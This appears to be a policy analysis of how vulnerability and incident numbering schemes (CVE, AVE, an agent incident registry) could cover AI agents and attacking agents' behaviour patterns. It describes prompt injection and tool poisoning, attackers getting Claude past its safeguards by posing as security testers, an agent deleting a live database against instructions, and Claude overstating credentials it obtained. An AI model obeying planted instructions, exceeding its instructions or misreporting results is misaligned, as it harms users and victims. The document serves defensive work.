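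*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) counts attacks against agents by cause instead of by repair, and identified 284 distinct attacks in 98 sources. It separates two attacks if the mechanism or the part of the system under attack differs materially, or if another difference, such as how the attacker gets access or what triggers the attack, makes it a different process. A difference in the prompt's wording, the victim's model or the attacker's goal is not enough. Hidden instructions in an email and in a web page may therefore count as one attack, while hidden instructions and malicious code in the same file count as two.

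This rule handles rewording much better than CVE's does, but the resulting IDs are less useful to customers. An ID for "instructions hidden in content" would apply to nearly every assistant on the market, and customers couldn't use it to decide whether to install an update.

The CVE Program formed an AI working group in August 2024, according to Zafran. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey by the group had produced "surprisingly mixed results" and that people still had trouble defining AI-related vulnerabilities. By October the group had drafted a playbook on when to assign CVE IDs for problems such as prompt injection. According to CVE Program board minutes, the group believes most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

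### Flaw or intended behaviour

People also disagree about whether an agent's behaviour is a flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* describes a way to run commands through Claude Code by giving a file a malicious name. VulnCheck, the CNA, scored it 8.4 out of 10, but the record is marked "Disputed". The next ID, CVE-2026-35022, was also for Claude Code but has been rejected. Vulners reproduces the reason, which is that Anthropic's help text warned users to run the agent's non-interactive mode only in directories they trust, so the behaviour was intended.

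The second decision follows CVE's rules, but oddly, it lets a developer reclassify an agent's dangerous behaviour as intended by documenting it, which makes users who never read the help text no safer. Anthropic now also gets to decide on such reports first. According to Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, it became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope covering software and services that it develops, maintains or distributes.

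OpenAI, which is also a CNA, generally assigns IDs for important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, according to its published policy (OpenAI, 2025). It excludes unsafe model behaviour, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and generally does not reserve IDs for problems on its own servers. CVE has allowed IDs for hosted services since 2024, so OpenAI's policy on these services is narrower than the rules require.

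Many other AI companies have no stated position. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Vendors declared issues related to AI features out of scope more often than any other kind. A researcher who finds that an agent behaves dangerously may therefore have nobody to report the behaviour to and no ID for it.

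### Extending CVE or building something else

The working group's playbook would extend CVE only modestly, by explaining how existing rules apply to AI products. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* also argues for keeping IDs for the software around a model. This is practical because frameworks and applications have versions and someone can repair them, but it leaves weaknesses in the model itself without an ID.

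Larger changes to CVE do not seem close. More than 700 people registered for a CVE Program (2026) forum on AI that July, but participants discussed the large number of flaws that AI finds in other software and reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

Bieringer and colleagues argue that adapting existing reporting to AI security is "doomed to fail". Their best argument is that most known attacks on AI work against many kinds of model, whereas a flaw in ordinary software belongs to particular code. Defenders would learn almost nothing from an entry recording that a certain model can be fooled by altered inputs, since virtually all models can. Bieringer and colleagues would rather record which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice. They also point out that many of these weaknesses have no reliable fix, so a researcher who follows the usual practice of staying silent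 until the supplier has repaired the flaw may never be able to disclose it.

They instead propose an independent body to oversee AI security reporting. Organisations would collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so developers could prepare for many at once. Reports would contain more about the system and its intended use than a CVE Record does.

The argument is convincing for weaknesses that nearly all models share. "Doomed to fail" is too strong for AI products in general, because the CVE records for mcp-remote and GitLab work well. Bieringer and colleagues also accept that CVE can be relevant to AI, and cite a CVE ID for TensorFlow, a package for building models.

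### Three newer efforts

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, announced in April 2026 that it had become a CNA as part of its work on securing agents. *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) gives the initial scope as vulnerabilities in the alliance's own software tools, so the alliance is not the numbering authority for agents in general. It is also organising research with existing CNAs on how to coordinate disclosure of agent-specific flaws. Any new IDs that result will be CVE IDs under CVE's counting rules.

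Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) uses its own numbers. Chak argues in *Why we built AVE* that CVE assumes a flaw in code and a patch that removes it, whereas an attack on an agent may consist of ordinary sentences, which an attacker can rephrase endlessly. Researchers were also giving the same attack different names, such as "tool poisoning" and "tool description injection".

AVE had 48 records when Chak described it. They cover attack classes that affect MCP servers, system prompts, plugins and skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. AVE-2026-00047, for instance, covers passwords written directly into an agent's components. AVE is more like CWE than CVE, since one record can apply to any number of products. Chak sees AVE and CVE as complementary: a flaw in the code of an MCP client gets a CVE ID, and a skill file that tells an agent to steal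 passwords falls under an AVE number.

Each AVE record includes a "behavioral fingerprint" that describes what the attack looks like in text, so that a scanner can find it in a file before an agent runs. Despite its name, the fingerprint does not describe what an attacking agent does on a network.

The severity scores have a weakness, because a single score for a whole attack class has to assume a particular kind of agent. The scoring method averages a conventional CVSS score with a second score for ten features of the agent, such as memory and access to tools, and then adjusts the result. In Chak's own example, the same prompt injection might score 4.0 in a simple chatbot and 8.5 in a well-equipped agent.

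### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) assigns IDs to events involving AI agents. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) calls it "CVE for agent incidents". For example, AIR-2025-0061 refers to a July 2025 event in which a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the registry frozen on 5 September 2026, with 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. The team gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including CVE entries, threat reports and court records. Software suggested duplicates by comparing identifiers, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every suggestion. Merging removed 115 candidates. The registry never reuses a number, and if two records later turn out to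 be the same, the old number points to the surviving record.

A record can cover an event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability. A campaign with hundreds of malicious files still gets one record. If attackers exploit a flaw after it is disclosed, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question about whether anyone was harmed. Because a record can cover a vulnerability, some flaws have both a CVE ID and a record ID. EchoLeak, in which a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, is both CVE-2025-32711 and AIR-2025-0039.

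Every record must quote a sentence from a source that the team has retrieved. The team then codes, among other things, how the event became public, who acted, and whether a real party suffered harm.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
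| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved harm. The table shows why this percentage does not measure the risk of using an agent. The percentage would fall if researchers published more demonstrations, even if agents became no safer. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

The paper reports no measure of agreement between coders. One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person checked all 487 records while able to see those labels. Such a check can catch mistakes, but it cannot show whether two people would have chosen the same labels independently. In 113 records, it was debatable who acted. Of the records in which the agent acted, 33% involved actual harm, but that share could be anywhere from 27% to 42% depending on how one settles the debatable cases.

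This matters more for the labels than for the numbers, which others just copy. Ownership may be a bigger obstacle to wide use. Enkrypt AI reserves all rights to the data and asks people to contact it before reusing the data, though it has promised an open licence. X-Force's copyright was a similar obstacle in 1999. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that they have a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

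| Scheme | What one number refers to | Who assigns it | What happens to duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A vulnerability in one or more products | Hundreds of CNAs | CNAs keep one ID and reject the other |
| AVE | A class of attack on agents | The project's makers | Chak gives no rule |
| AIR | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Enkrypt AI | A curator merges them, and old numbers redirect |

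### What incident reports would add

An ID is only as useful as the information recorded under it, and reports on agents often lack the details needed to compare cases. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of tool access in any of their 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources gave no information on whether a safeguard had worked.

The 23 experts whose views Pustozerova and colleagues collected want incident reports to follow an agent's whole run, because an attack may develop over many steps that each look harmless. They propose these additions:

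| Part of the report | Fields |
|---|---|
| The run | Messages between agent and user, reasoning, data read and changed, and the origin of outside data |
| Autonomy | What the design allowed, and what the agent did without approval |
| Tools | Tools available, with versions; calls made, with inputs and responses; actions on the operating system |
| Authority | The agent's identity, its login tokens, who delegated the task, and which components trusted each other |
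| Other agents | The planned and actual arrangement of agents, the protocols they used, and their messages |

Several fields separate what an agent could do from what it did. This distinction would help with signatures, because a record of an agent's tool calls shows much more about its habits than a list of its installed tools.

The proposal is mainly for agents that an attacker has compromised, where the victim runs the agent and has its logs. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that the same description could also be used when an agent causes the incident, and mention the OpenAI case. The operator in that case had the agents' records and cooperated, but a criminal who runs an agent will not file a report.

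The same limit applies to the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the coalition behind it has more than 120 members, including Cisco and CrowdStrike, and that participants would have to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records. If AI companies took part, their records could cover criminals who use hosted models, but they would not cover attackers who run open-weight models on rented computers.

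Privacy is another difficulty. Full logs may contain personal data and trade secrets, so Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough that each covers many incidents. But a signature is most useful when it is rare. A report that recorded only "used stolen credentials" would omit that the password arrived shortened. Investigators would need access to a more detailed version, and the experts leave open what it should contain and which fields should be mandatory.

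### Numbering what an attacking agent does

Two of the existing schemes can assign a number to an attack carried out by an agent. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists GTG-1002's use of Claude Code as incident 1263. AIR can also number such attacks, because it accepts campaigns and its "Rogue Agents" category includes agents that an adversary operates. That category is very broad, and also covers an agent that exceeds its owner's instructions with no criminal involved.

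Neither scheme can give a recurring behaviour a single number, because each new attack gets its own. An analyst could write that another agent "behaved as in incident 1263", but that campaign involved many actions, so readers would have to guess which one the analyst meant.

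## What an identifier for agent behaviour would have to look like

No published scheme assigns numbers to recurring agent behaviours, so the comparison of possible identifiers, the counting test and the sample record below are original analysis. They build on CVE's rules and published accounts of real agents.

### Campaign, technique or pattern

Suppose a hospital and a bank each plant a false password on a decoy server, and at both an intruder tries to log in with the password but leaves out the same part. The two security teams might want to name the campaign, the technique or the pattern.

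A campaign identifier would cover both break-ins only if they belonged to one operation. Analysts would judge this from shared servers, accounts or stolen files, which is how OpenAI and Hugging Face found they had the same case. The name would stay correct because it refers to a past event, but it would do little to help analysts recognise anything new after the operation ended. The hospital could use it to find other victims' reports and check its own logs for the same addresses.

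People also confuse campaign names with names for attackers. They use "GTG-1002" for the 2025 campaign, but GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that these designators refer to actors. If the group attacked again with a different model, it would keep its number.

A technique identifier would cover any login with a stolen password, whether by a person, a script or an agent. ATT&CK already has such identifiers, and they last for years. The hospital could use one to check whether its security products detect the technique, but not whether its intruder resembled the bank's.

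In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) show how little a list of techniques may reveal. They gave risk scores, from 0 to 100, to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The group GTG-1002 scored 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because it had Claude chain the techniques together and act on the results, and ATT&CK had no number for that. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues were discussing new categories with MITRE. These would be useful, but two unrelated agents that both chained techniques together would still share a number.

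A pattern identifier would cover any session in which the intruder sends back the planted password with that part missing. The hospital and the bank would have a match even if different criminals had attacked them with different models. The name would be useful as long as attackers ran a scaffold that shortened secrets this way, which might be years or only until the next update.

| What the number names | Matching rule | How long it stays useful | What a defender could do with it |
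|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign | Evidence of a single operation, such as shared accounts or servers | Indefinitely as a reference, but for detection only until the operation ends | Find related reports and look for the same indicators |
| A technique | The same goal and general method, whoever uses it | Years | Check whether defences cover the method |
| A pattern, with the configurations that have produced it | The session shows the features listed in the record | Until the model, the scaffold or the attacker's instructions change | Search logs, rank alerts and link cases across organisations |

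Campaigns and techniques already have numbering schemes, so an identifier would add most if it named a pattern of behaviour. The record should list every configuration of model and scaffold known to produce the pattern, but the identifier should not be tied to any one of them. Victims seldom know which configuration attacked them, and an identifier for each configuration would go out of date with every model update.

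### Why "independently fixable" has no counterpart

CVE's main test for counting two flaws separately is whether a programmer could repair one without repairing the other. Attackers don't want to repair their agents, and defenders can't do it for them. The scaffold's developers could change how it handles secrets, but the agent would then send the whole password, which would leave the hospital no safer and with one less way to recognise the intruder. Attackers could also keep using the old version.

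A test based on repairs would also give the wrong count when several models behave alike. CVE's count for products with the same flaw depends on whether they share code. Suppose agents running on 40 different models all respond to a blocked login by searching the same folders for another password. The models' developers may have trained them on similar text, or trained one on another's output, or the folders may be the obvious place to look. Usually nobody could tell which explanation was right. Under CVE's rule for doubtful cases, the behaviour would then get 40 numbers, and an investigator who did not know the model would not know which number to cite.

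### Counting by detection rule

A more promising test is whether one detection rule or countermeasure covers both observations. Defenders control their own rules, and MITRE asks a similar question when it decides whether a proposed technique is new. The test works well for the shortened password, because a rule that compares attempted logins with the planted password would catch it whichever model was running, so one number is enough. Malware that checks for commands every five seconds needs a different rule and would get a different number.

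The test fails when a countermeasure is broad. If the hospital required a code from the user's phone as well as a password, this would block shortened, guessed and stolen passwords, and the test would count all three as one behaviour. An AI company could stop everything an attacker does on its service by closing the account, so the test would count all of that as one behaviour too.

Restricting the test to detection rules does not solve this, because an analyst can join any two rules with "or" to make a single rule that covers both behaviours. A test closer to CVE's would treat two observations as different behaviours if somebody could write a rule that catches one and misses the other. That is nearly always possible, for instance by adding the time of day to the rule, so almost every observation would count as a new behaviour.

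Attackers could also inflate the count. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage actor, GTG-20006, whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Each rebuilt program might need a new detection rule and therefore a new number, much as one changed byte was enough for a new number under the Common Malware Enumeration. The cycle of testing and rebuilding stayed the same. Anthropic could see this cycle in the actor's use of Claude, but a victim would have seen only an unfamiliar program.

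The count can therefore depend on where the observer is. The agents that left messages for one another on a package server and a German wiki raise the same difficulty. One sentence can describe what they did in both places, but the two services keep different logs, so a defender would need a separate rule for each.

In a workable version, each record would contain one matching rule, fixed in advance, about a single observable choice. A new observation would get the record's number only if the unaltered rule matched it. Anyone who wanted a new number would have to show that no existing rule matched, and report how often the new rule matched the agent's sessions and unrelated ones. People would still disagree about what counts as a single choice, as they do about "independently fixable" in CVE, but a reviewer could easily spot a rule that joined two unrelated features with "or".

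If it is unclear whether two patterns are the same, separate numbers seem safer. If a curator merged them by mistake, the bank could wrongly conclude that it was facing the hospital's intruder. Duplicate numbers are easier to correct, because the curator can merge them later and redirect one to the other. Until then, the curator could mark the two records as overlapping, much as Mann and Christey suggested for database entries.

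### A sample record for GTG-1002

A trial record for GTG-1002 shows how much of this information is public. Most of it comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and some from Guru and colleagues. The record has to name a behaviour of the group's agents rather than the group itself, and the best candidate is how the attackers organised the work. The identifier, confidence ratings and review date are invented.

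| Field | Public facts | Left blank by the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | EXAMPLE-0001 | Not applicable |
| Pattern | A framework splits an intrusion into small tasks for Claude, keeps the results between sessions, and waits for a person's approval before risky steps | The framework's code |
| Matching rule | Draft: one account shows all the features above | Any threshold or tested rule |
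| Observed conditions: dates | Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days | When the activity began |
| Observed conditions: model | Claude | The version |
| Observed conditions: scaffold and tools | Claude Code on Kali Linux, a system for security testing, with MCP servers for tasks such as running remote commands and controlling a browser | Names of the scanners, password crackers and other attack tools |
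| Observed conditions: prompt | The operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests | The wording |
| Observed conditions: targets | About 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed break-ins | Their names |
| Observed conditions: pace | Several operations per second at the peak | How the pace varied |
| Observed conditions: autonomy | AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work | How Anthropic calculated this |
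| Evidence | Anthropic's account of activity on its own service | Logs and indicators of compromise |
| Frequency | None published | How often the pattern appears in this group's sessions and in other people's |
| Confidence | High that the pattern occurred, low that it distinguishes this group | Not applicable |
| Related numbers | Incident 1263 in the AI Incident Database; ATT&CK techniques including T1021.004, T1210 and T1560 | Not applicable |
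| Review date | 13 May 2026, six months after publication | Not applicable |

Another company would need several of the blank fields filled in to find the pattern. OpenAI or Google could look for accounts that send many small hacking tasks and pause for approval, but legitimate security testers may work the same way, and nobody has published how often they do. A victim could do even less with the record, since it contains no addresses or file hashes and the approvals happened outside the victim's network.

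According to Anthropic's account, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. This detail might have helped victims more, because if the agents tried to use those credentials, a target might have seen login attempts with passwords that none of its staff had ever set. Anthropic does not report whether this happened, so it can't go in the record as a known trace.

The estimate of autonomy also needs a stated measure. Anthropic estimated the human operators' share at 10–20% of total effort, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. In one of its two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the person's share in these examples is between about 1% and 14%.

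The two confidence ratings measure different things. Kumar and colleagues give each record in the Agent Incident Registry a single rating, which is high for 457 of the 487 records and medium for the rest. They allow a medium rating when only a secondary source is available. A single rating suits a registry of events, but for a pattern, a first-hand source can establish that something happened without showing that it is unusual.

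A behaviour record should show which of its fields are blank. The CVE Program lets a record mark a product as "unknown" if nobody has established whether it is affected, and recommends resolving this within a reasonable time. A behaviour record could treat a missing model version the same way.

The review date would have been useful for GTG-1002. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the group's way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, and that free frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of it. A pattern that might have pointed to one group in November 2025 was therefore common ten months later. A curator should keep the number, so that old reports still make sense, but mark the pattern as widespread and propose it to MITRE as a technique. Many patterns that help attackers will probably spread too, because attackers copy what works, but they have no reason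 to copy a pattern that doesn't help them, such as a shortened password.

CVE's rules forbid IDs for flaws deliberately built into a product for teaching or research. A list of agent behaviours should still include patterns seen only in tests. Controlled tests are the easiest way to measure how often a pattern appears, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend them as a way to learn what traces agents leave before real harm occurs. The record would need to state that nobody had yet seen the pattern in an attack.

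### Who could assign the numbers

AI companies can see the prompts and tool calls on their own services. Cloud companies can see the machines they rent out and those machines' network traffic, and victims can see what happened on their own systems. So an AI company is best placed to notice GTG-20006's cycle of rebuilding malware, and a victim to notice a shortened password.

Anthropic already does part of a numbering authority's job by issuing GTG designators. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, uses them to index Anthropic's reports and lists 37 designators for the September 2026 report. But each designator refers to an actor seen on one company's service. Public reporting links GTG-20006 to the group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which already had at least three other names.

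Even an AI company can be wrong about who is using its service. Anthropic describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid AI service, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Attackers may also be wrong about which model they are using. A criminal group, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. If one of those customers attacked a company, investigators who recovered the customer's files might record the wrong model.

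Attackers can also spread an attack over several providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which splitting the writing of malicious code between Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either model alone. They also describe a real campaign in which attackers used DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for harder work, such as assessing vulnerabilities. Neither provider would have seen the whole pattern. CVE has Roots to settle overlaps between CNAs, but AI companies have no such body for agent behaviour.

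If attackers run an open-weight model on computers they control, no AI company sees the activity, not even the one that made the model. A cloud company might notice something if the computers are rented. Otherwise, victims, security companies and researchers who run decoys would have to assign the identifiers.

Each of these organisations would therefore need some authority to assign numbers, and a neutral coordinator would need to merge duplicates. Duplicates would probably be more common than in CVE, because an AI company and a victim might describe the same behaviour from evidence that looks completely different.

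### First refusal when a company's own model attacked

There is a case for giving AI companies the right of first refusal that CVE gives suppliers, since they may be the only ones who know the exact model version and have the tool calls. But they would have the same conflict of interest as suppliers. A company might prefer to call the behaviour ordinary misuse or delay publishing. It could also be tempted to exaggerate, because a dramatic account of an attack can advertise the model's abilities and the company's skill at catching criminals.

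A more practical difficulty is that investigators may learn which model an attacking agent uses last, if at all, whereas people who report a software flaw nearly always know which product it is in. OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Under CVE's 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have lost its right of first refusal before it knew its agents were involved, and Hugging Face could not have known whom to ask.

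It would be better for whoever first documents a pattern to number it, after checking the existing records. The AI company could not block the entry but could add evidence or dispute it. CVE already allows both, through Authorized Data Publishers and the "disputed" tag. If the company's own staff had been running the agents, as at OpenAI, someone independent should settle any dispute.

### An alert standard and an exchange

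Mittelsteadt and colleagues made two proposals in a May 2026 report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Both would make a numbering scheme for behaviours easier to run, though neither includes one.

Their agent security alert standard would set a common format for public warnings, mainly from AI companies. It would define terms such as "AI agent" and "degree of attack automation". Alerts would give the exact model version, the scaffold and any method used to get around the model's safeguards, in a form readable by people and software. This would fill many of the blanks in the sample record. The standard would also set expectations for reporting speed. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the activity, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that OpenAI reports only every few months.

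Following the pyramid of pain, they would give low priority to file hashes and IP addresses and the highest priority to tactics and techniques. They would also rank the attacker's tools high, because only a limited number of tools suit a given attack. They would include behavioural patterns, such as chains of actions, but consider the methods for defining these too immature for reliable sharing. This order makes sense for detecting attacks, but for linking them, tools and behavioural patterns probably deserve a higher place than techniques, because GTG-1002's techniques looked ordinary.

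Mittelsteadt and colleagues want an industry group to start the work, preferably the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the Model Context Protocol. A standards body such as NIST could take over later. They concede that companies might adopt the standard unevenly or ignore it.

The other proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would collect signals from AI and cloud companies, warn those at risk and coordinate action against attackers. It would be modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, an anti-fraud body that Google launched in 2024. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of those shared were new to the organisations that received them.

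Members of the new exchange might install sensors that detect suspicious patterns in requests to their AI services, or they might run a shared network of decoys. Electricity companies already do something similar through a programme called CRISP, in which devices on their networks automatically send data to a central team of analysts. CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. But AI companies would have to inspect far more innocent people's activity than utilities do, because they would be looking for customers attacking somebody else rather than for attacks on themselves.

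The exchange would be well placed to coordinate behaviour identifiers because it could see both halves of an attack split between two providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that attacks using open-weight models on private computers would remain hard to observe. They consider the United States the most natural sponsor, but suggest also looking at a "trusted middle power" or several governments because US cybersecurity funding is uncertain. CVE nearly lost its contract in 2025, which is a good reason to take that advice.

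### What AI companies share already

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), described its information-sharing arrangements to a US congressional subcommittee in June. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information voluntarily, within limits that the companies' experts and lawyers helped to define.

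The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It defines threats as attempts to break into or manipulate frontier AI models. A criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital does not clearly fit this definition, although information about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks would fall under capabilities of concern. The companies could presumably widen the definition if they wanted to share behavioural signatures.

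The forum includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run three of the largest clouds. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore overstate the problem somewhat when they object that its membership rules exclude cloud platforms, whose data may be essential. The absence of smaller cloud companies, the Chinese developers of many open-weight models, and victims is more serious.

In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against conflating information sharing with incident reporting and incident response, because a mechanism meant to do everything may do each part badly. A shared identifier would not require merging them. It could appear in a private message between two companies, a report to a regulator and a public alert, each with its own rules about who may read it.

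### Should attackers be able to read the entries?

Customers learn what to repair from a published CVE Record, though it may also help attackers. Publishing a behavioural pattern shows attackers what to change. If criminals read that hospitals are looking for shortened passwords, they could alter their scaffold the same afternoon. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that agents might read security alerts themselves and adapt. GTG-20006 had already automated something similar for its malware.

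A two-part record would reduce the risk. The number and a general description would be public, while only vetted defenders would get the exact matching rule. CVE already lets people use a reserved ID in private before the details are public. But anyone without the rule would have to guess from the description whether they had seen the same behaviour, which was the problem with the NFS flaw in 1999. Small organisations would suffer most, because many lack the staff or expertise to take part in closed sharing schemes. Making each rule public after a set period, such as 90 days, might help.

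Publication may sometimes help defenders directly. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which 130 professional security testers attacked a network that contained decoys. Those who had been told there might be decoys worked more slowly and made less progress, even if they never encountered one. An agent may not become cautious in the way these people did, but its operator might.

Attackers could also imitate a published pattern to make an attack look like someone else's. Palo Alto Networks describes a similar deception, in which attackers fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies to researchers' decoy systems, which led other defenders to block those companies. A match should therefore never be the only evidence of who carried out an attack.

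Whether to publish a pattern right away depends on what attackers would lose by avoiding it. If they would have to give up something useful, such as splitting work among several agents, defenders lose little by publishing the rule at once. An accidental pattern that attackers can easily remove is worth keeping private for a while. The shortened password can no longer be kept private, because Pasquini and colleagues have already described it publicly.

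### Privacy and incentives

The evidence for a pattern may include conversations, the model's reasoning and data stolen from victims. Companies that share it could break privacy law, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that a break-in at the exchange could expose it all. They suggest techniques such as computing on encrypted data, which let several organisations analyse their data together without handing it over. Leaving most of the data out is simpler. The matching rule for a shortened password can be written without including any conversations, and the frequency field needs only counts. This works less well for a pattern like GTG-1002's, where other companies might need to read real prompts to judge whether they had a match. The owners of stolen API keys also need protection, since the logs would appear to show them attacking people.

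Incentives may be the weakest part of the plan. A company that publishes a pattern pays for the analysis and risks bad publicity and legal trouble, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and strangers. As of May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues also saw uncertainty about the future of the main US law on sharing cybersecurity information and how to interpret the EU's data protection rules.

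The Global Signal Exchange is evidence that large technology companies will share data on crime, and Anthropic has chosen to publish more over time. Its September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several groups, unlike its account of GTG-1002. CVE also attracted hundreds of voluntary members, partly because a CNA controls when and how it describes its own flaws. AI companies might value the same control over how the public hears about attacks that used their models.

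But software companies also assign CVE IDs because their customers need them to find the right update. Nobody needs a behaviour identifier to use Claude or ChatGPT, so customers are unlikely to demand one. Governments and large companies could create some demand by writing contracts that require their AI and cloud suppliers to issue alerts in the standard format, with identifiers where they exist. These contracts would not bind developers of open-weight models whose customers just download a file.
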